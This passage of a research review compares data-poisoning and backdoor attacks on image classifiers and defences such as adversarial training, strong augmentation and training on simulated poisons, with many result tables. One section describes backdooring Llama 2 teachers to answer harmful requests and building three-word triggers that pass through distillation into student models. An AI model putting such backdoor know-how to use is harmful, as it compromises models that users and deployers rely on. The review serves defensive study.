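Learning the patch can reduce a network's loss much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Suppose an ordinary network gives a photograph of a cat with a yellow square a 99% probability of "cat". The loss is about 0.01, so learning the square could reduce it by at most 0.01. Now suppose an adversarially trained network gives the photograph only a 50% probability of "cat" after the inner step has altered it. The loss is about 0.69, and learning the square could eliminate nearly all of it because the inner step cannot remove the square.

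Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. One trigger set the blue values in a small region to zero, which Weng and colleagues regard as a non-robust pattern, yet adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 72%. Without any adversarial training, adding layers that remove noise from a network's internal representation raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 99.6%, even though the network had no resistance to evasion.

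*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that published its reviewers' comments. One reviewer accepted that adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant, but thought it unrealistic for an attacker to poison half of a class. Another found the explanation too weak because it rested on one example of saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction. This reviewer asked whether penalising the input gradient, which measures how sharply the loss changes when the input changes, would have the same effect.

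Weng and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10 and reported the results in their reply:

| Strength of the gradient penalty | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under evasion attack | 0% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 13.2% |
| Attack success rate | 45.3% | 80.2% | 88.9% | 99.3% |

The penalty made the backdoor more effective, but most of the increase came before the network had gained any useful robustness. The weakest penalty added 35 percentage points to the backdoor's success rate and less than one point to accuracy under adversarial attack.

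The main objection to the paper by Weng and colleagues concerned the word "trade-off", which implies that any gain in resistance to evasion reduces resistance to backdoors in general. The NeurIPS meta-review suggested the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images already belong to the target class. Weng and colleagues had mainly tested this kind of poison, known as clean-label. They told the reviewers that dirty-label attacks succeeded about equally often under standard and adversarial training.

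Granziol found the opposite effect of a gradient penalty in experiments with dirty-label poison. The penalty is closely related to adversarial training because, for a small budget $\varepsilon$ measured by Euclidean length,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\approx\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\big\|.$$

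Granziol penalised the square of the gradient's length and used a small L-shaped trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger penalties lowered attack success. Randomly cropping and flipping the images did not stop the attack on its own, but with the penalty added, the attacker needed a much higher poisoning rate.

The labels may explain the difference. To learn dirty-label poison, a network has to classify a photograph of a dog as "cat" because it contains a small mark. The mark must affect the output more than the dog does, which requires a sharp response that the penalty discourages. With clean-label poison, the marked photograph already shows a cat, so a mild response to the mark is enough to lower the loss. The experiments also differed in their triggers, networks and penalties, so they do not isolate the effect of the labels.

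### Detection before training and removal after it

Trainers can look for poisoned images before they train the final model. One method, spectral signatures, trains an auxiliary network on all the data and then removes the images that produce unusual activity inside it. Weng and colleagues made this method's task easier by specifying which class the attacker had targeted and setting the number of images to remove to exactly the number they had poisoned. They measured the share of removed images that were poisoned.

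| CIFAR-10, poisoned share of the training set | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poison, ordinary training | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Clean-label poison, adversarial training | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |

The numbers in the bottom row are about what a trainer would get by removing images from the target class at random, since with clean-label poison the poisoned images make up 50%, 10% and 5% of that class at these three rates. A second method, which sorts the images into two clusters by the activations they produce in the model, scored 48%, 10% and 5%. Weng and colleagues found similar failures on ImageNet.

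The adversarially trained networks were easier to repair. Once Neural Cleanse has found a likely trigger, the trainer adds it to images of every class and trains the model further to ignore it. This method usually works poorly on complicated triggers. When Weng and colleagues used a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network, but from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the remaining success rates were 39.8% in the ordinary network and 4.0% in the adversarially trained one. The trigger reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one.

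Both comparisons changed two conditions, because the ordinary networks were trained on dirty-label poison and the adversarially trained ones on clean-label poison. Clean-label poison might be harder to detect under any kind of training, and its backdoor might be easier to remove. The results are still a reason to follow adversarial training with a search for triggers. Weng and colleagues suggest this combination as a quick way to resist both evasion and backdoors.

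### Distorting images instead of changing their colours

Adversarial training that limits changes to pixel values can barely alter a bright patch used as a trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, therefore tried other kinds of change in the inner step. In spatial adversarial training, this step moves pixels short distances to find the distortion that raises the loss most. The image usually remains recognisable, but the distortion can ruin a small checkerboard trigger.

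Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and first varied the ordinary pixel budget. Their clean-label poison carried a 3-by-3 checkerboard and made up 0.5% of the training set. Attack success rose with the budget and was 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. (One sentence in the paper describes Weng and colleagues as having found that adversarial training strengthened backdoor robustness. The figures and the rest of the text make clear that they found the reverse.)

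Gao and colleagues concluded that Weng and colleagues had overlooked the effect of the budget, although Weng and colleagues had tested budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 in their reply to the reviewers and found attack success above 99% at each one. The poisoning rate may explain the disagreement. At 16/255, Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned one image in twenty. The networks and triggers also differed. Neither group tested several poisoning rates at a budget of 16/255, which would settle the question.

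Spatial training removed the patch backdoor with a much smaller trade-off. The table also includes a blended trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. The images with this trigger had changed labels and made up 5% of the training set.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random distortions | 83.7% | 45.0% |
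| Checkerboard patch | Spatial adversarial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Random pixel noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Pixel-based adversarial, budget 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Random changes worked less well than adversarial ones at about the same clean accuracy, so choosing the worst-case change does matter.

Each type of adversarial training failed against one of the two triggers. Pixel-based training was ineffective against the patch except at the largest budget, and spatial training left the blended backdoor with a success rate of about 80%. The small size of the blended changes may explain why pixel-based training handles them better than the patch. A picture blended in at 10% strength changes each colour value by at most about 25 steps out of 255, and often by much less, so a budget of 4 can undo a good part of it. Spatial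 training uses small distortions, which leave a large, faint picture mostly intact.

Gao, Wu and colleagues tested more conditions in the journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Spatial training with a small budget worked against clean-label patches at various poisoning rates. Defending against dirty-label patches required about three times the smallest budget, and even that was not enough when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. Pixel-based training at 8/255 nearly eliminated blended triggers of up to 15% strength and greatly weakened those of 20%.

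The journal version also tested a trigger made of faint waves across the image, which the attacker adds without changing any labels. Pixel-based adversarial training at 12/255 reduced the attack's success rate to about zero, with clean accuracy of about 78%. Adversarial training therefore does not always help clean-label attacks, and its inner step can defeat them if the trigger is weak enough.

### The combined method and its cost

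Because a trainer rarely knows which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two defences into composite adversarial training. The inner step first distorts the image and then changes its colours, here with a pixel budget of only 2/255. They tested the method against seven attacks, including three patch attacks with changed labels, and compared it with other defences. One of these defences, neural attention distillation, repairs a model after training but needs a small set of clean images.

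| Dataset | Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural attention distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural attention distillation | 61.8% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined adversarial training | 56.2% | 5.5% |

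The combined method kept the success rate of every attack on CIFAR-10 below 6%. It reduced clean accuracy by about 13 percentage points there and by about 20 on CIFAR-100, where one blended trigger still succeeded 23% of the time. Repairing the model after training kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost 7 points higher, with a modest increase in risk, so a trainer with trustworthy clean images might prefer it, at least on that dataset.

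In the journal version, Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by mixing each adversarial change with a random one. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial change, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the defence still worked, but with 60% the defence usually failed. The revised combined method brought the success rates of most attacks below 10%, though the wave trigger stayed above that level. Patch backdoors also partly survived when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set.

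An attacker who knows about the defence could design poison to survive it. In the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who repeatedly retrained a network adversarially and adjusted the poison to match. This attack never succeeded more than 3% of the time against pixel-based training at 8/255. But it was not a strong attack even against ordinary training, where its best result was 49%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was too difficult, so a better method might succeed. They did not report an adaptive attack on the combined method.

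### A faint trigger that mostly survived

In January 2025, Xu, Koffas and colleagues introduced Grond, a backdoor that appeared to resist adversarial training even though its trigger was very faint, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They searched for a single pattern that pushes almost any image towards the target class and used it as the trigger. It changes each colour value by at most 8/255, and the attacker adds it only to correctly labelled images of the target class.

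Grond goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker also trains the model and supplies it to the victim. After each pass through the data, the attacker resets the weights that respond unusually strongly, which spreads the backdoor across the network and makes it harder to remove.

Xu and colleagues write that adversarial training does not decrease the attack's success. Their own results on CIFAR-10 show a decrease for all three networks, although the backdoor remained effective:

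| Network | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, adversarial training | Accuracy under evasion attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 62.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.1% | 85.8% | 59.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.1% | 64.3% | 58.7% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile if the evasion test allowed changes of 8/255. A trigger that fits within that limit is itself an evasion attack. On ResNet-18, the trigger made the model assign 89.7% of images to the target class. Since 90% of CIFAR-10 test images belong to other classes, it must have caused errors on about 80% of the test set. Accuracy under the strongest attack of that size could then be at most about 20%, far below the reported 62%.

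Either the evasion test used a smaller budget than the trigger, or its search missed a change the attacker already knew. If the training budget was also smaller than the trigger, the result would be weak evidence about adversarial training that covers the whole trigger. If the training budget matched the trigger's size, the inner step must have failed to find the trigger during training. Manoj and Blum's guarantee assumes that the search finds the true maximum, so Grond would not contradict it in either case.

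### Backdoor-like behaviour without poisoned data

Adversarial training can also produce something like a backdoor by itself. To save computation, some trainers use fast adversarial training, which replaces the ten-step search with a single large step. This reduces the computation for each weight update from eleven times that of ordinary training to about twice. But the network may suddenly become very good at resisting single-step changes and lose its resistance to all others, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

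Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, explain catastrophic overfitting as a backdoor that the network and the single-step attack used in training create together. The attack's changes to the images come to contain a pattern specific to each class. Since every altered image keeps its correct label, the network can lower its loss by relying on the pattern instead of the image itself. They compare the altered images to weak unlearnable examples.

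They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the run shown here, the collapse came in the 13th pass through the data.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under single-step attack | Accuracy under 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust version before the collapse | 54.7% | 34.3% | 17.9% |
| End of training | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0% |
| End of training, with a penalty on unusual weights | 74.8% | 46.8% | 22.7% |

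A trainer who tested the final network only with single-step attacks would think that its robustness had more than doubled.

Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation by penalising changes that resembled the average change for their class. This prevented the collapse in two network designs and on two datasets, as expected if class-specific patterns cause it. Methods for removing backdoors also helped. One pass of further training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, although the problem tended to return. The penalty on unusual weights prevented the collapse in all three runs.

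The same penalty worked against some real poison. When Zhao and colleagues added class-wise unlearnable noise of 4/255 to CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 17.5% clean accuracy. The penalty raised this to 86.7%, which was about the same as adversarial training, and took less than half the time. With noise of 8/255, the penalty reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training.

Catastrophic overfitting resembles a backdoor, but nobody chooses the trigger or a target class, and the pattern leads the network to the correct answer. There is no evidence here that an outsider could use the pattern to control the network. The practical danger is that a trainer who adopts the fast method to save computation may end up with no protection against evasion.

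### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement about backdoors comes from differences in experimental conditions. The table lists the results for image classifiers, including Manoj and Blum's opposite result on MNIST.

| Experiment | Poison labels | Trigger | Poisoned share of training set | Defence and budget | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Changed | Faint "X", within the budget | 5% to 30% | Pixel-based, 0.3 | Fell from 100% to between 0% and 5% |
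| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small patch | 5% | Pixel-based, 8/255 | Rose from 64% to 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small patch | 1% | Pixel-based, 8/255 | Rose from 15% to 89% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small patch | 0.5% | Pixel-based, 12/255 and 16/255 | 100% at 12/255, about 0% at 16/255 |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Small patch | 0.5% | Spatial | Fell from 100% to 3% |
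| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Changed | Blended picture | 5% | Pixel-based, 4/255 | Fell from 98% to 5% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Changed | Blended picture | 5% | Spatial | Fell from 98% to about 80% |
| Granziol, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Changed | Small L shape | Varied | Gradient penalty | Fell as the penalty grew |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Faint pattern of 8/255 | 5%, and the attacker controls training | Adversarial, budget not stated | Fell from 98% to 90% |

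The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends mostly on whether the inner step can undo the trigger. Pixel changes can counteract a faint "X", a blended picture or a faint wave, and distortions can break up a checkerboard. In those cases, adversarial training lowered attack success whether the poisoned examples had correct or changed labels. If the trigger survives, the network has fewer competing features to rely on, and the backdoor may become stronger.

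Dirty-label attacks often succeed nearly 100% of the time under ordinary training, so adversarial training can barely raise their success rate. Simple clean-label attacks usually start with lower success rates, so an increase is easier to see. This may be why the harmful effect appears mainly in clean-label experiments, even if models rely on robust features to the same degree in both.

The overall poisoning rate can be misleading when the attacker poisons only one class. A rate of 0.5% is 5% of the target class in CIFAR-10, while poisoning half of a class in ImageNet gives a rate of only 0.05%. If a trigger survives and appears in many examples, learning it lowers the training loss more. Larger perturbation budgets or distortions may then fail to prevent the backdoor, as they did against patches at the highest poisoning rates in Gao and colleagues' journal tests.

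In these experiments, adversarial training is riskiest with a moderate pixel budget on data that may contain bright trigger patches. Moderate pixel budgets are also common in training against evasion attacks. Training with spatial changes reduces the backdoor risk but lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points. The combined method defends against more triggers but lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points. Training on simulated poisons is another way to match the inner step of adversarial training to the attack.

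## Experiments with models, starting weights and other training procedures

A model that tolerates one kind of poisoning may have no resistance to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared three classical models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 8,000 training images from each. Two of them, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees, each of which sorts images by a series of tests on single pixels.

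In one attack, Khan and Abusaqer gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In another, they drew a white three-by-three square in the bottom right corner of some images and relabelled them as class 0. These are the results on MNIST:

| Model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 20% of labels flipped | Clean accuracy, 5% backdoor poison | Attack success, 5% backdoor poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
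| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 100% |

The flipped labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points and that of the forest by less than 1, yet the forest learned the backdoor perfectly. On Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels again lowered the forest's accuracy by less than 1 point, and the backdoor succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every model.

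Voting probably explains the forest's results. With 20% of labels flipped at random, about 80% of the images similar to a given 3 are still labeled "3", and each wrong label appears on only about 2% of them. Trees trained on different random samples learn different errors, which mostly cancel in the vote. The white square always appears with the label 0, so every tree can learn the same rule, which voting would not cancel. In a standard forest, each tree trains on about 63% of the examples, so most of the trees see any given poisoned example, whereas in partition-and-vote training only one model does.

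The linear models could also learn the backdoor easily. MNIST digits rarely reach the corner of the image, which leaves the kind of spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described.

Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so the forest's accuracy loss on MNIST amounts to 15 images. Random label flipping is also a weak attack. If an attacker consistently relabelled one kind of image, the trees would learn the same mistake, and their vote would offer much less protection.

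### Why known starting weights help an attacker

A trainer who starts from published weights can freeze them and train only a new last layer, or fine-tune every layer. Training from scratch starts from random weights.

Frozen layers give the attacker a fixed target. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the frozen layers compute for an image $x$. The new last layer gives the image a score $s(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x) + b$, and a positive score means "cat". In a feature collision, the poisoned cat photograph $p$ has nearly the same representation as the chosen dog $t$, so their scores must be close:

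$$|s(t) - s(p)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\varphi(t) - \varphi(p)\|.$$

The attacker can compute the representations of the poison and the dog and shrink the distance between them before the victim starts training. The weights $w$ that the victim's training finds matter little, because a last layer that classifies the poison as a cat will probably classify the dog as a cat too.

A convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons $p_j$ so that the target's representation is a weighted average of the poisons' representations, with positive weights $c_j$ that add up to 1. The target's score is then the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, $s(t) = \sum_j c_j\, s(p_j)$. If every poison scores as a cat, so does the target, although no single poison has to match it. Bullseye Polytope is an improved version of this attack.

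Fine-tuning changes $\varphi$ during training, which can separate the poisons' representations from the target's. Training from scratch starts from random weights the attacker has never seen and produces a different $\varphi$, so poisons that collide with the target in the attacker's network may not do so in the victim's. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, suits this case better because it imitates the effect of a training step instead of relying on one fixed representation.

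In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared six attacks under common conditions. For the frozen case, they pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, 25 of them poisoned. For training from scratch, they used all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Both cases had a poisoning rate of 1% and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows attack success over 100 trials for each network.

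| Attack | Frozen layers that the attacker knows | Frozen layers of unknown networks | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

Bullseye Polytope gives the clearest evidence that knowing the starting weights helps an attacker. Its attack's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a different network. The results in the last column also reflect a change in the amount of data, so they do not isolate the effect of starting from random weights.

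*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) tested fine-tuning, which the benchmark did not. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 100% of trials with frozen layers and 80% when the victim fine-tuned every layer. The attacker's task was easier here because the budget was 16/255 and the layers had already been trained on clean CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning alone is therefore a poor defence if the attacker knows the starting weights.

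Keeping the network secret is not a reliable defence. When Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 250 of 2,500 training images, feature collision succeeded 17% of the time against networks the attacker didn't know. The success rate rose to 69% when they crafted the same number of poisons on several network designs at once.

Attacks based on collisions sometimes succeed even against models trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the collision attack Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials, compared with 32% for Witches' Brew, when the victim used the same network design as the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time against the attacker's own design, a ResNet-18, but 25% against a MobileNetV2 and 8% against a VGG11.

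### Augmentation, optimiser and dataset size

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced four published attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed the conditions. The clean-label backdoor makes images harder to recognise before adding a visible patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives training images nearly the same internal representation as images with the patch, without adding the patch to them.

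| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalised and augmented images, Adam | 42% | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Normalised and augmented images, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Layers pre-trained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
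| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The augmentation consisted of random crops and horizontal flips, which are standard in image training. Every attack was much weaker with augmentation, and the clean-label backdoor nearly disappeared. The experiment also rescaled the pixel values, however, so the crops and flips may not account for the whole drop. An attacker who expects augmentation can prepare for it, as Geiping and colleagues did by including random crops and flips when crafting their poisons.

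The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adjusts it for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD were significantly harder to poison, but only their comparison using the convex polytope attack supports this. That attack's success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD (19% according to the main text). The feature collision attack succeeded slightly more often with SGD, but with 100 trials that difference could easily be chance.

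The effect of the network's design also depended on the attack. Replacing a small AlexNet with a ResNet-18 cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 4%, but lowered that of the clean-label backdoor by only 6 percentage points. Pre-training on different data weakened three attacks but made the convex polytope attack succeed every time.

To test the effect of dataset size, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78% and the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. In the common benchmark setting, none of the four attacks showed a steady trend. The same poisoning rate can therefore be much more dangerous at one dataset size than at another, which makes results from datasets of different sizes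 hard to compare.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

A model can also inherit a backdoor through its labels. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model. These probabilities serve as the student's labels, so a backdoored teacher can poison the student's training even when the inputs are clean.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation passes backdoors from one language model to another. They used six teachers based on Llama 2, each with an existing type of backdoor. Five of the backdoors made the teacher answer harmful requests, and the sixth made it respond negatively to mentions of OpenAI. With the trigger present, the teachers showed harmful behaviour 10% to 93% of the time, while students distilled on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, did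 so less than 6% of the time. The triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students had almost no chance to copy the teachers' response to them.

De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger to pass through distillation, using three words that are common in the expected training text but rarely appear together. The attacker fine-tunes the teacher to misbehave when all three are present. Each word alone shifts the teacher's output probabilities slightly towards the bad behaviour, usually too little to change its answers. The student learns these small shifts from many examples and then responds to the full trigger, even if it has hardly ever seen the three words together.

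In the clearest test, the trigger made the model reply in French. Students did so 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and less than 4% of the time without it. This worked for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 students, and for a Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. A Llama 2 student gave harmful answers 25% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it, which suggests that a backdoor had transferred. A Mistral student did so about 21% of the time with or without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but showed no sign of a backdoor. The Qwen2.5 student gave harmful answers 63% of the time with the trigger and 45% without it.

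De Muri and colleagues checked their explanation by removing every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, then gradually putting them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more examples.

This attack requires more control than ordinary data poisoning, because the attacker fine-tunes and distributes the teacher. The attacker must also guess what text the student will train on, though a rough guess can be enough. Words chosen for one English dataset often worked on another, but words from a mathematics dataset transferred poorly in the French test. A trainer who distils on unusual or private text should be harder to attack.

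### Training on simulated poisons

Ordinary adversarial training looks for changes that raise an image's own loss. A targeted poisoner changes some images in order to alter the prediction on a different one. Geiping and colleagues therefore replaced the inner step of adversarial training with a small poisoning attack. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It splits the images at random into simulated poisons and simulated targets. In the strongest version, about three quarters become poisons.
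2. It temporarily gives the targets a wrong label, the one that occurs most often among the poisons.
3. It alters the poisons, within the perturbation budget, so that training on them would push the current network towards the wrong label for the targets.
4. It puts the two groups back together with their true labels and updates the weights on the whole batch.

In a batch of 128 images, about 96 act as poisons and 32 as targets. If "cat" is the most common label among the poisons, step 3 searches for changes that would teach the network to call the targets cats. With gradient matching, this means choosing the changes $\delta$ that maximise

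$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_p + \delta),\, y_p\big),\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\, y_{\text{wrong}}\big)\Big),$$

where $x_p$ and $y_p$ are the poisons and their labels, and $x_t$ are the targets. The cosine is 1 when a training step on the poisons would move the weights in exactly the direction that teaches the wrong label. Step 4 then trains the network to classify the targets correctly even in the presence of these poisons. The search takes only five steps, compared with 250 in the original attack, but it can use the victim's current network, which a real attacker has to approximate.

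Geiping and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The defence used the same type of attack as the attacker in each row:

| Attack | Training | Success without defence | Success with simulated poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Frozen layers | 100% | 10% |
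| Feature collision | Frozen layers | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Frozen layers | 55.6% | 24.8% |

Most of the targeted figures come from 20 trials. A defence that failed 14% of the time would still block all 20 attacks about 5% of the time, so an attack success rate of 0% does not show complete protection. Training against gradient matching also worked against the other attacks, reducing the success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 3.3%. The trainer may therefore not need to guess the exact attack method, at least among attacks that make small changes to pixels.

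Where possible, the attackers adapted to the defence by training their own networks with the same defence and settings before crafting the poisons. When layers were frozen or the model was fine-tuned, they also knew the defended starting weights exactly. MetaPoison was an exception, because Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poisons for it. They also tried an attack that included the defence's simulated poisons when crafting their own, but this made the optimisation too difficult and weakened the attack. A better optimisation method might make this kind of attack more damaging.

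Geiping and colleagues compared several defences against Bullseye Polytope with frozen layers:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
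| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 minutes |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Filtering by clusters of activations | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |

Simulated poisons kept accuracy almost 11 points higher than ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. The two defences were about equally effective, since attack success rates of 5% and 10% differ by only one trial in 20. The filters did better still, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the test favoured them because the attack gathers many poisons around one target and Geiping and colleagues gave the spectral method the expected number of poisons. In the from-scratch test with gradient matching, simulated poisons protected much better than the filters.

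Training from scratch with this defence took 4 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training, and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. Some of the protection stays in the weights. When Geiping and colleagues trained the early layers with simulated poisons, froze them, and then trained the last layer normally on poisoned data, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded only 20% of the time. A publisher of pre-trained models could therefore do the slow training once for many users.

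### Strong augmentation

Geiping and colleagues point out that some kinds of augmentation are simple versions of their defence. Mixup blends pairs of images, which simulates a poisoner laying a faint copy of the target over a training image. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle of the image. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. None of them requires searching for the worst change, so they add little training time.

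In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested data augmentation methods, including CutMix and mixup, on CIFAR-10. They first planted a backdoor by adding a four-by-four patch to every training image in one class. With ordinary training, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 85%. CutMix reduced attack success to 36% and raised clean accuracy to 94%, while mixup changed neither figure.

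The 9-point rise mainly restores accuracy lost to the poison. If every training image in a class carries the patch, a network can learn to identify the class by the patch alone and then fail on the class's clean test images, which make up a tenth of the test set. When only 10% of the class carried the patch, ordinary training reached 94% accuracy. CutMix added 1 point and reduced attack success from 57% to 23%.

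Borgnia and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 against Witches' Brew, with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255. The adaptive attacker crafted poisons on a network trained with the same defence as the victim. MaxUp, the last method in the table, creates four versions of each image with different cutouts and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
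|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Despite the paper's title, there is a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the adaptive attack. The augmentations that lowered accuracy by less than 1 point still let the attack succeed at least 60% of the time. MaxUp limited the attack's success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy by 6 points. MaxUp was still both more accurate and more resistant to the adaptive attack than the stronger DP-SGD setting. Small differences in the table mean little. Borgnia and colleagues report 20 runs with one target each, which cannot produce figures such as 1% or 77%,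 so some rows must come from a different number of trials.

Adapting the attack helped most against four-image mixup, raising attack success from 5% to 55%. A blended image still contains the whole perturbation at lower strength, and the attacker can account for this. CutMix pastes a rectangle at a random position that the attacker cannot predict, which may be why the adaptive attack did no better than the basic one against CutMix.

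For patch backdoors, Geiping and colleagues compared different simulated patches. The attacker put either a square of random colours or a small Firefox logo on 5% of the training images.

| Patches simulated in training | Success with the coloured square | Success with the logo | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 92% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92% |
| Patches optimised to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% | 92% |
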